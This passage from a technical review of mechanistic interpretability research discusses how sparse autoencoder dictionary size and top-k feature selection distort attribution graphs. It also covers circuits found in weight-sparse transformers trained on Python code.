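Recent work has measured how dictionary size affects individual features more often than how it affects circuits. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), when a GPT-2 dictionary was enlarged from 3,072 to 12,288 features, a measure of how reliably features respond fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. The number of features allowed to be active at once also grew, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. It still matters for circuits, because larger dictionaries are meant mainly to add rare features, and an unreliable feature may be missing from a graph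 even on a prompt where it belongs. In a medical imaging model, *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports broad, mixed features in small dictionaries and fragmented or permanently inactive ones in large dictionaries, and uses an intermediate size.

How a dictionary selects its active features can also affect whether an attribution graph predicts an intervention's effects correctly. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention in the previous layer then lowers the second score to 2.8. An attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second feature falls from 3 to 2.8 and the third stays at zero. In fact, the third feature replaces the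 second, so the second falls to zero and the third rises to 2.9.

In five pairs of public dictionaries for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, Li compared the predicted changes in feature activations with the real ones. The median error was 0.739 for the usual graph, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Repeating the selection after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121.

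The corrected graph predicted the features more accurately than the usual graph, but when Li converted the predicted features back into activations, it predicted the change in the model's choice of verb less accurately. The features that enter and leave the selection add up to a larger change than the one that occurs in the model. The sudden jumps therefore seem to come mostly from the dictionary. In a dictionary without a fixed limit, features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change in activations, compared with 73% to 84% in the five public pairs.

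Li also trained several dictionaries on the same model with different random seeds and transferred graphs between them. When each dictionary kept only its own selected features, much of a graph disappeared, and the missing part was on features just below the selection cutoff. Two researchers with dictionaries of the same size could therefore draw noticeably different graphs of the same computation.

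### Units that are useful without being canonical

Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers keep using autoencoders, but try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task, whether that is detecting a concept, removing knowledge or steering the model's output. They offer no rule for choosing the size, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

This reply works well for claims about interventions, because the result of an intervention is a fact about the model, whichever graph suggested it. Suppressing a feature subtracts a specific vector from the model's activations. Someone using another dictionary might describe that vector as two features or as half of one, but subtracting it would have the same effect.

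The reply helps much less with claims about how many features a circuit has, whether two prompts share a circuit, or whether a concept is missing from a circuit. For "during", whether two prompts share a circuit depends on the size of the dictionary and on how the researcher groups the features. Such a result should hold across several dictionary sizes and seeds before anyone treats it as a property of the model.

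### Training the network to have a small graph

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI object that feature graphs may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose. They avoid the second network by training the language model itself with most of its weights at zero. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

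The nodes can then be as fine as the architecture allows, each one a single MLP neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's vectors, or one coordinate at which a module reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is a single nonzero weight. The simplest MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one coordinate and writes to another, has three nodes and two edges.

Sparse weights also make the coordinates less arbitrary. Mixing the coordinates of a sparse matrix usually makes many of its zeros nonzero, which violates the limit on nonzero weights. The case for using one node per coordinate is therefore much stronger here than for the attention neurons in GPT-2.

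Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target while all other nodes were held at their average over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

The whole circuit for one task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit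 uses 9 of those edges. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough that someone could have found the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

They also ran the opposite test, removing only the nodes in each circuit. This severely damaged performance, so the few nodes in the circuit were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the method to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have their own explanation, which is not true of ordinary models.

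Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. A small graph of a specially trained model also gives researchers little information about a model that someone else has already trained. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

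Token positions remain merged in these circuits because the search keeps or removes a node at every position at once. Some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. In a few cases, the researchers manually merged nodes that looked redundant. They think this was harmless but warn that such merging can hide superposition.
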